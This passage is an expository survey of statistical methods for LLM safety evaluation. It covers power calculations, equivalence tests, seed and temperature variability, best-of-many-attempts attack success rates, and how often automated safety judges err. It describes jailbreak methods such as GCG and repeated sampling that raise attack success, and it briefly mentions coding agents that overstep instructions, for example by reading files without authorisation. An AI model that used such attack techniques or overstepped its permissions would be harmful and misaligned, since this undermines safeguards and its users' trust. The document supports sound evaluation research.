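Here δ is the difference to detect, and K is the number of responses sampled from each model for each prompt. σ² is the average variance of a model's score on a single prompt, which comes from the random choice of words. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies from prompt to prompt, and it shrinks when the same prompts are hard for both models. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the responses have no randomness, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

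Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect for a fixed number of questions. For 198 questions, with the same ω² and a response variance of 1/6 for each model, Miller finds that sampling ten responses per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More responses per question cannot lower it below about 6.6 points, because they do not reduce ω².

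*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies paired formulas to two public leaderboards, which rank models by ability. It calls the gap between two models resolved if the test has enough questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Among 40 comparisons of small open models on four tests, 11 were unresolved, including every gap of 2 points or less and no gap above 5 points. The MMLU-Pro test has 12,032 questions, and few safety sets have even a twentieth as many prompts. Still, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were unresolved, and six were unresolved after an adjustment for questions on the same subject.

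An unresolved gap may still be real. A gap becomes statistically significant at 1.96 standard errors but remains unresolved until it reaches 2.8. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair of models, the measure adds no information to the p-value. It is more useful for planning, and in a check on three pairs of models, the recommended number of questions did give a power of 80 to 83%.

In the 40 comparisons, a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper is the paired one above. Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake with standard calculators. Some return the number of questions for each of two separate groups, and a user may then multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models to account for pairing. This omits the second model's variance and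 halves the answer. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. Kotawala doesn't claim that any published evaluation made this mistake.

A paired test needs the result for every prompt. Developers who publish only two percentages force outside readers back to the unpaired calculation.

### Small studies exaggerate

Low power also means that studies that do find a significant difference tend to overstate it. Suppose two models have true harm rates of 10% and 7%, and an evaluator gives each 300 separate prompts. The standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, and the power is about 26%. A measured difference must reach about 4.5 points to be significant. The true difference is 3 points, so every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least half.

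Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use the term "exaggeration ratio" for the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power, which is harmless, but it becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. For the study with 300 prompts per model it is about 1.9, so an evaluator who reports only significant results will on average report a difference of nearly 6 points. With rates of 1% and 0.5% and 400 prompts per model, the ratio is roughly 3.

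When power is below about 10%, significant results also point in the wrong direction fairly often. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey in which the children of the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to be girls than other parents' children (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference could hardly be more than 1 point. If it were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

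These calculations require a guess at the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman now sees the calculations' value as mainly rhetorical and would not use them in practice. The arithmetic is not in dispute. The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, so it disappears from the average if researchers publish every comparison.

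Card and colleagues found the same problem in language research before chatbots were common. They looked at GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests on which researchers competed for the top score. Its smallest test, WNLI, had 147 items. They estimated that a new model would have to beat the leader by 5.26 points on WNLI for the improvement to have an 80% chance of being detected, but papers claimed an average improvement of 1.72 points. On two other tests, with about 1,800 items each, the average claimed improvement was also too small to have an 80% chance of detection. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

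Safety research with much larger budgets has faced the same limits. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 study in which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to reason about written safety policies. They found that some of the key results would have been inconclusive on the public prompt sets alone.

### When a small set is enough

Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets, but they also give reasons for using small ones. The first is that a small set can reveal a large effect. They cite an attack study that reached very high success rates on only 50 requests, a result that doesn't need elaborate statistics. By the formula for separate prompts, 17 prompts per condition are enough to distinguish an attack success rate of 90% from one of 50%, and 50 per condition can detect a fall from 50% to 24%.

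A small benchmark can be enough to detect a large effect, such as that of a new attack on a weak defence, or of a defence that blocks most of the harmful responses an attack would otherwise produce. It doesn't help a developer whose model already gives few harmful responses. If the harm rate starts at 10%, a test needs about 70 prompts per condition for 80% power, even when the defence eliminates all harmful responses.

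The second argument is that strong attacks take a lot of compute. GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text that will make a model comply, runs the model 256,000 times per request at its default settings, so attacking all 520 AdvBench requests would take more than 130 million runs. Using fewer requests and a stronger attack can also increase statistical power, because the attack moves the harm rate away from zero. Detecting a halving of a 1% harm rate takes 4,670 prompts per model, but if an attack raises the rate to 40%, detecting a halving takes about 80. The test then measures resistance to that attack, which may not be what the developer wants to know.

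Cost is a weaker reason to keep over-refusal sets small, since each harmless question needs only one ordinary response. Beyer and colleagues also point out that small sets may save nothing across the field as a whole. If every team picks its own 50 requests, the next team has to rerun all the earlier methods to make a fair comparison.

The third argument is that a well-chosen subset can stand in for the full set. Beyer and colleagues cite research in which 100 selected questions closely predicted models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with over 15,000 questions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods of predicting full scores from a subset on 19 benchmarks, using at most 50 questions for each new model. When the new models resembled those already tested, most methods beat the plain average of a random sample,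 but careful selection of questions contributed little. A random sample worked about as well as any if the researchers also used the earlier models' results to learn how scores on the sample relate to full scores, which reduced the average error by 37%.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the new models were better than the earlier ones. None of the previously published methods consistently beat the plain average, and a correction that Zhang and colleagues introduced gave only modest gains. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern on seven datasets. When the methods had only weaker models to learn from, every structured method except Zhang and colleagues' correction did worse than a random sample.

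Subsets are therefore reasonable for tracking small variations on a familiar model. Using one to test a new safety method is riskier, because the method is meant to change which prompts a model fails, and the subset was chosen using models that failed on different prompts. These studies measured accuracy, so it is unclear how well their methods would predict harm rates. Even a perfect subset only reproduces the score on the full set, so if 50 prompts predicted AdvBench scores exactly, the evaluator would still have only the statistical power of the full 520 prompts.

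### "No significant difference" is not "equally safe"

Developers often want to show that a change did no harm, for example that a faster version of a model is as safe as the old one. A non-significant test can't establish this. With true rates of 10% and 7% and 300 prompts per model, about 74% of studies will find no significant difference, even though one model is safer. If a study measured exactly those rates, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1.5 to 7.5 points.

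An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two models differ by a meaningful amount, and the evaluator needs evidence to reject it. The evaluator first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, such as 2 points. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that the first model is worse by at least the margin, and one to reject the same for the second model. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the models equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

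Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance. The number of shared questions needed to support such a claim depends on how often the two models disagree, and the median disagreement rate across 1,707 comparisons was 12%. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that an evaluator needs 1,855 shared questions, or 7,722 if the analysis doesn't pair the two models' answers to each question.

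Those figures are somewhat too low for 80% power. Singh's formula adds 1.645 and 0.84, which is right for a single one-sided test. An equivalence claim has to pass two, and if the models are truly equal, the formula gives it only a 60% chance of passing both. The corrected version is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (share of prompts on which the models disagree) / margin²

This gives about 2,570 shared questions. The two book-club chatbots also disagreed on 12% of prompts, and 145 prompts were enough to detect the 8-point difference between them. Singh's 1,855 is correct for the weaker claim that a new model is not worse by 2 points or more, which is often all a developer needs to show. The 2,570 and 1,855 figures both assume that the true difference is zero, and any real difference raises them.

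Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studies what happens when evaluators replace a judge with a newer version. It calculates its margins from the results, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be. In one replication with a sample of 33, the limit was so wide that the paper advises reading the result as inconclusive.

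In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, after registering a margin of 2 points below which a difference would be too small to matter. The study compared direct questions with three scaffolds, which are programs that have a model work in steps or divide a task among several copies. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the overall share of safe responses by 0.8 points. With about 60,000 graded responses, these drops were both statistically significant and equivalent within the margin, so the effect is probably real but too small to matter by Gringras's standard. In a smaller experiment on factual questions, a change of format lowered scores by 1 point, which was neither statistically significant nor shown to be equivalent.

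Averages can also hide large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with the third scaffold, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Two models with the same average can also differ on individual prompts. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right.

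A margin of 2 percentage points is also far too wide for rare harms. If the old model's harm rate is 1%, a new model with a rate of 2.9% would be within the margin even though its rate is nearly three times as high. Tightening the margin to half a point would take about 6,800 prompts per model if the two models are tested on separate sets of prompts.

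## How much do the random seed and the temperature change a safety score?

When the book-club publisher turned on the chatbot's reasoning, 16 of 200 responses gave away an ending. A second run with the same chatbot and prompts might have given away 21. The temperature sets how randomly the chatbot chooses words, and the seed fixes which random choices a run makes.

### Why one prompt gets different responses

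A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software running the model divides the scores by the temperature, T, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the chatbot starts its reply to "who did it?" with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time, a ratio of 4 to 1. A temperature of T raises this ratio to the power 1/T. At 0.5 the ratio is 16 to 1, so "Sure" drops to 6%. At 2 it is 2 to 1, so "Sure" rises to 33%. At zero the formula divides by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, and the chatbot always starts with "Sorry".

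If replies that start with "Sure" always name the murderer, this prompt has a 20% probability of a harmful response at temperature 1. One run samples only one response. Reusing the seed makes that response repeatable, but no more typical. Wang (2025) adds in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a fixed seed works only for exactly the same model, so it cannot cancel the noise when comparing two models.

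### Why temperature zero still varies

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens. The same prompt often gets different responses even at temperature zero, where no random choice remains and the responses should be identical.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores on a busy server and a quiet one. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the response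 may then differ.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into SGLang, a program for running models. Evaluators who run a model themselves can therefore get repeatable responses if they accept the delay. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still treats the problem as common.

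Runs of the same prompt have more chances to diverge when responses are long, as they are for models that reason before they answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On 30 competition maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was about 9 and 5 points for the two reasoning models and less than 2 points for the two ordinary models. On 500 problems, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

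### How often single prompts flip

In *The Instability of Safety* (latest version October 2026), Larsen measured how seeds and temperature affect refusals. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in all. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its responses do not all get the same label.

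| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

On average, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The figures in the last column are higher partly because they mix temperatures and partly because more runs give a prompt more chances to flip. A prompt that gets an unusual label 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping over five runs and a 64% chance over 20. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs, and the same models would look much less stable in a study with 100 seeds.

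Many flips are between refusal and partial compliance. Most safety benchmarks use only two labels, which would reduce the 20-run average from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as harmful, or to 11.4% if it counts as safe.

Copyright requests were the least stable. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree, which was true of 7% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. A request for a passage from a novel is borderline because quoting two lines is harmless but quoting a chapter may not be. A benchmark without such requests would probably show fewer flips.

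Some of the flips come from the judge. When Larsen replaced Claude with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge of the Llama 8B responses, the flip rate rose from 27.3% to 32%. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the roughly 35,000 responses that both labelled. Keeping only the responses they agreed on cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%, though Larsen warns that this filter may also remove real variation in borderline responses.

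Claude, the judge, also labelled identical responses inconsistently, since Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and Claude gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. Claude therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 50 of the 81. The problem was much smaller for Llama, with mixed labels for one prompt in 643.

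For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single run matched the most common label over all 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Taking the majority of three runs raised agreement to 95.1%, and taking the majority of ten raised it to 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the most common label over five seeds, a single run agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The single-run percentages are slightly too high because each run is also one of the runs that define the majority.

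Larsen concludes that single runs misclassify about 7.5% of prompts. That is fair if the aim is to sort prompts into safe and unsafe ones. When estimating a harm rate, however, a prompt that gets a harmful response 30% of the time should add 0.3 to the expected count of harmful responses, and neither outcome of a single run is a mistake.

Larsen tested small models and acknowledges that larger or closed ones may behave differently. The study also used only direct requests and had no human labels to check the judges against.

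### How much the total moves

A fifth of the prompts can flip while the harm rate hardly changes, because some prompts flip to harmful as others flip to safe. To work out how much the total varies, let xᵢ be the probability of a harmful response to prompt i. The between-prompt variance is the variance of xᵢ across prompts, and the within-prompt variance is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). With n independent prompts and K responses to each,

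variance of the harm rate = ( between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K ) / n

With K = 1, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), so the formula gives the ordinary standard error. The usual interval from one run therefore includes the randomness from the seed.

If a model always complies with 30 of a benchmark's 300 prompts, always refuses 210 and has a 50% chance of complying with each of the other 60, its expected harm rate is 20%. Only the responses to those 60 prompts can vary between seeds. The number of them that comply has a variance of 60 × 0.25 = 15, so its standard deviation is 3.9 responses, or 1.3 percentage points. The compliance probability has a variance of 0.11 between prompts, so the choice of prompts adds a standard error of √(0.11/300), or 1.9 points. The combined standard error is √(1.3² + 1.9²), or 2.3 points.

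The seed adds more variance in this example than in Larsen's data. About as many prompts flip in both, but most of those in Larsen's data favor one outcome, so they add less variance than prompts that are equally likely to go either way. The seed can also matter slightly more than the choice of prompts. If the model refused all of the other 240 prompts, the harm rate would be 10%, and the error from the choice of prompts would be 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 from the seed.

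The choice of judge can change a safety score more than the random seed or the temperature does. On the responses that both of Larsen's judges labelled, Claude marked 8.3% as full compliance and Llama 70B marked 5.6%.

### More samples or more prompts?

For the benchmark with a 20% harm rate, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Design | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, 1 response each | 300 | 2.3 points |
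| 300 prompts, 5 responses each | 1,500 | 2.0 points |
| 300 prompts, unlimited responses | no limit | 1.9 points |
| 600 prompts, 1 response each | 600 | 1.6 points |
| 1,500 prompts, 1 response each | 1,500 | 1.0 point |

For estimating a single model's harm rate, collecting responses to new prompts is at least as good as collecting the same number of repeat responses, provided the new prompts are independent and of the same kind. Repeats are useful when evaluators have run out of good prompts. Miller suggests increasing K, the number of responses per prompt, until the within-prompt variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-prompt variance. If the prompts' probabilities of a harmful response are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two responses per prompt cut the total variance by a third compared with one response, and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more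 than two-thirds.

Researchers often run a benchmark with several seeds and report the spread as an error bar. This measures only how much the results vary when the same prompts are repeated. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 questions the same way every time, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The spread over seeds is zero for both, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the score on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy", and this error bar applies only to that, not to the score over a wider population of similar questions, which NIST calls "generalized accuracy".

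Repeated runs are much more useful in a paired comparison of two versions of a model, because pairing cancels most of the error from the choice of prompts but none of the randomness of each run. In the example with 60 coin flips, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by 3.6 points or more about one time in 20. With that much variation, a developer could also gain a point or two by publishing the best of several seeds.

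Wang found that, across many tests of ability, the randomness of responses usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a paired comparison needs a difference of about 8 points to reach significance with one response per task, and 2 to 4 points with enough responses per task to average out the randomness. The balance could differ for safety sets, where models refuse many of the prompts every time.

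### Which temperature to test at

Repeating runs at one temperature does not show how the score would change at another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes noise that averaging reduces, such as variation from the choice of items and from repeat runs, from the effects of choices such as temperature and scoring method. It recommends reporting how much the score changes with those choices. The quantity being estimated is therefore the score at a particular temperature. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that their unsafe rate depends on the generation settings, the judge and the prompts.

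Testing at temperature zero has practical advantages. Beyer and colleagues describe it as the dominant setting in research on attacks and defences, so using it makes a new result easier to compare with old ones. It also requires only one response per prompt, because a second would nearly always get the same label. Since the score hardly varies between repeated runs, a developer can more easily tell whether a recent change broke anything. For a product that runs at a very low temperature, the score at temperature zero is also close to the quantity the test should estimate.

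Most chatbots sample their responses, so the harm rate at temperature zero can be lower or higher than the rate users experience. Suppose that 60 prompts each have a 40% probability of a harmful response, and that the first word decides the outcome. Sampling at temperature 1 gives about 24 harmful responses, and temperature zero gives none. If the probability is 60%, sampling gives about 36 and temperature zero gives all 60.

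Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Temperature zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance. With one answer per question, the total variance stays the same, but sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce it. In another example, the rounding raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

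The case for testing at the deployed temperature is stronger when the claim is about what users will see. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs when compute allows, and higher-precision arithmetic for anyone relying on a single run at temperature zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) accept temperature zero as a useful control but object to basing a safety assessment on it alone, because it hides responses that appear only some of the time.

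### One attempt or many

Those occasional responses matter most for attack success rates, because one harmful response in several attempts is enough. If every response has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one harmful response in N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 100 independent tries is 63%. The model is the same, but the estimand has changed from the harm rate per response to the attack success rate over 100 tries.

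The average harm rate doesn't determine the any-of-100 score, which is the share of prompts that get at least one harmful response in 100 tries. Suppose two models both have a harm rate of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of responding harmfully to every prompt, so its any-of-100 score is about 63%. The second always complies with one prompt in 100 and always refuses the rest, so its any-of-100 score is 1%. A user who asks once faces the same risk with either model, but someone who keeps repeating a prompt is far less likely to get a harmful response from the second.

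In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models the 313 StrongREJECT requests, once at temperature zero and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request. With 10,000 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as failures even if every response were safe.

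Nguyen and colleagues found a similar jump with 50 AdvBench requests and Llama 2 7B. The baseline attack success rate was zero under all three grading methods. When they sampled 100 responses per request at temperature 0.8, the rate rose to 100% according to a check for refusal phrases and 50% according to a language-model judge. Some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic, which the phrase check cannot detect.

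Temperature can also affect single-attempt and repeated-attempt scores differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested two Llama 2 models on 100 harmful requests with 49 combinations of sampling settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made harmful responses less likely for many prompts but raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small one, which becomes large over 49 attempts.

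Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates from different studies often cannot be compared. A comparison is meaningful, they say, when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would not help, because the trial would still be comparing different quantities.

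In one of their cases, a published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. The new method had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older one was graded on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The two percentages therefore don't show whether the new method is better.

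They also reran the baseline of a study that compared 17 methods using about 50 attempts per request but gave its baseline, the unaltered requests, only one attempt each. With 50 attempts at a high temperature, the baseline reached 83% on Llama 2 7B, close to the 88% that the study reported for its best method. These figures are only roughly comparable because the judges differed. The study's 160 "harmful" requests also include one for tips on using adult dating apps, which fails the second condition because there is nothing wrong with answering it.

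The argument applies to rates used as measurements. A red team that finds one harmful response has shown that the weakness exists, however many attempts it took. A single attempt is also not always the better measure, because the right number of attempts depends on how often the people of concern would try.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers can rarely correct a comparison afterwards unless the authors kept detailed records. If a study publishes the label of every response, anyone can calculate its success rate for any number of attempts, from one up to the number the study used.

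## How often are automated judges wrong, and what does that do to the score?

A judge produced almost every label in the studies above, and judges make two kinds of mistake. Suppose people have already sorted the book-club chatbot's responses into spoilers and harmless replies. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real spoilers that it flags (recall is another name for it). Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The harm rate the judge reports is then

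observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If the chatbot gives away the ending in 5% of responses, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the judge correctly flags 4.5% of responses and wrongly flags another 9.5%. The measured rate is therefore 14%, nearly three times the true rate. A chatbot that never gave away an ending would score 10%.

When harm is rare, specificity affects the score far more than sensitivity, because most of the responses that could be misjudged are harmless. Perfect sensitivity would raise the reported 14% only to 14.5%, while perfect specificity would lower it to 4.5%. At high rates, the judge's errors make the score too low instead. If an attack truly succeeds 90% of the time, the same judge reports 82%.

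### Errors that differ between models

If a judge has the same error rates on two models, it usually still ranks them correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks. True rates of 5% and 10% become 14% and 18%, so a 5-point gap becomes 4 points. The true gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), which is 0.8 here. The smaller gap is harder to detect, and the false alarms add noise. By the formula for separate prompts, the evaluator needs about 1,310 prompts per model instead of 430.

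Judge errors do the most damage when their rates differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from each. It also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless responses and 15% of the second's, perhaps because of how the second phrases its refusals. The measured harm rates are then 9.25% and 18.75%, a gap of 9.5 points between two equally safe models. With 300 prompts per model, the p-value for this gap would typically be below 0.1%. Using more prompts, or the same prompts for both models, does not remove this error.

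In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a test with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

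### How accurate safety judges have been

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier, which was trained for the task, and three small chat models given a short grading prompt.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Share of responses flagged |
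|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 3% |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The last column is calculated from the other three, which also imply that people called about 45% of the responses harmful. An evaluator could have reported a harm rate of 53% or 3% for the same responses, depending on the judge. The smallest model's accuracy was 57%, only slightly above the 55% it would have scored by passing every response.

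Gao did not tune the grading prompt and acknowledges that its wording may explain some of the low recall. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench built this set to validate it.

The same classifier did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues used 100 HarmBench requests to run five kinds of attack on four open models, and collected 6,642 human labels. They then tested four judges from 2024, including the HarmBench classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. On average, the judges scored only slightly above 50%. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

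Changing the threshold at which a judge flags a response did not make the judge reliable. JailJudge, another of the four, scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time on Llama's responses, depending on the attack.

On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. When three judges were all wrong about a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. Its accuracy would have stayed near 50% if the judges' errors were unrelated. A majority vote among such judges therefore removes few of the errors they share.

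The study's main limitation is that people labelled only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT's, had already flagged. Nearly all the others were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. People rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs (22%) as harmful, and the harmless outputs in the study are all ones that StrongREJECT's judge had wrongly flagged.

The figures therefore do not describe all outputs. For example, if StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and a judge is right about 55% of those and 99% of the rest, the judge's accuracy over all 1,000 is about 95%. The study also can't measure how much harm the judges miss among the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag. The hard cases still matter a great deal to an attack success rate, because it counts flagged responses.

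In a far larger comparison, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had both the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's judge grade 5,269,564 responses. StrongREJECT's judge consistently reported lower attack success rates, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The gap reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, and it differed noticeably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Because the gap varied, the choice of judge could change rankings more than a constant gap would. The comparison shows that at least one judge was wrong, but without human labels it can't show which. In a separate check, whether OpenAI's o1 came out significantly safer than a rival depended on whether people or a judge had graded the responses.

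Judges also differ by topic. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, the judge ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two judges did, but more about chemical and radiological weapons. A benchmark's mix of topics can therefore give extra weight to those where a particular judge misses harmful responses.

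A newer judge did well on a different kind of task. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do office work without causing harm, such as revealing a colleague's resignation in a shared calendar. GPT-5.6 Sol grades each attempt against a task-specific rubric. On 300 attempts by two models, it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time, close to the 93.3% rate at which pairs of reviewers agreed with each other.

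But the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 30 disagreements came from each model, or how many were false alarms rather than misses. If all 30 were false alarms on one model, that model's harm rate per attempt would be 20 percentage points too high.

### Why agreement can mislead when harm is rare

If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ) to account for agreement by chance:

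κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each flagged responses at random, at their usual rates. *SARSteer* (2025), on a defence for models that take audio input, compares a judge's labels with people's on 500 responses. They agreed that 183 were unsafe and 271 were safe. The judge alone flagged 43, and people alone flagged 3. Observed agreement is 90.8% and chance agreement is 51.2%, so κ is 0.81.

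These counts give a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. If the judge kept those rates on a set in which only 2% of responses were harmful, agreement would fall slightly, to 86.5%, but κ would drop to 0.20 and precision would fall from 81% to 13%.

Kappa can therefore be low even when raters nearly always agree. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two people agreed on 90.8% of responses when judging whether they were refusals and 85.8% when judging whether they were safe, yet κ was lower for refusals (0.67 against 0.71). In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), on coding agents that overstep their instructions, one judge's κ was 0.85 for unauthorised file reading and slightly below zero for two rare violations. When violations are rare, a few disagreements are enough to bring κ down to about zero.

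A judge can also have a high κ when all its errors run in one direction. The judge in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 responses, with a κ of 0.90, but all five errors were false alarms. In one control condition, it reported an attack success rate of 32.3%, far above what people found. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail scores, a biased judge with a κ of 0.81 led to false findings about 37% of the time, in tests that should produce them 5% of the time.

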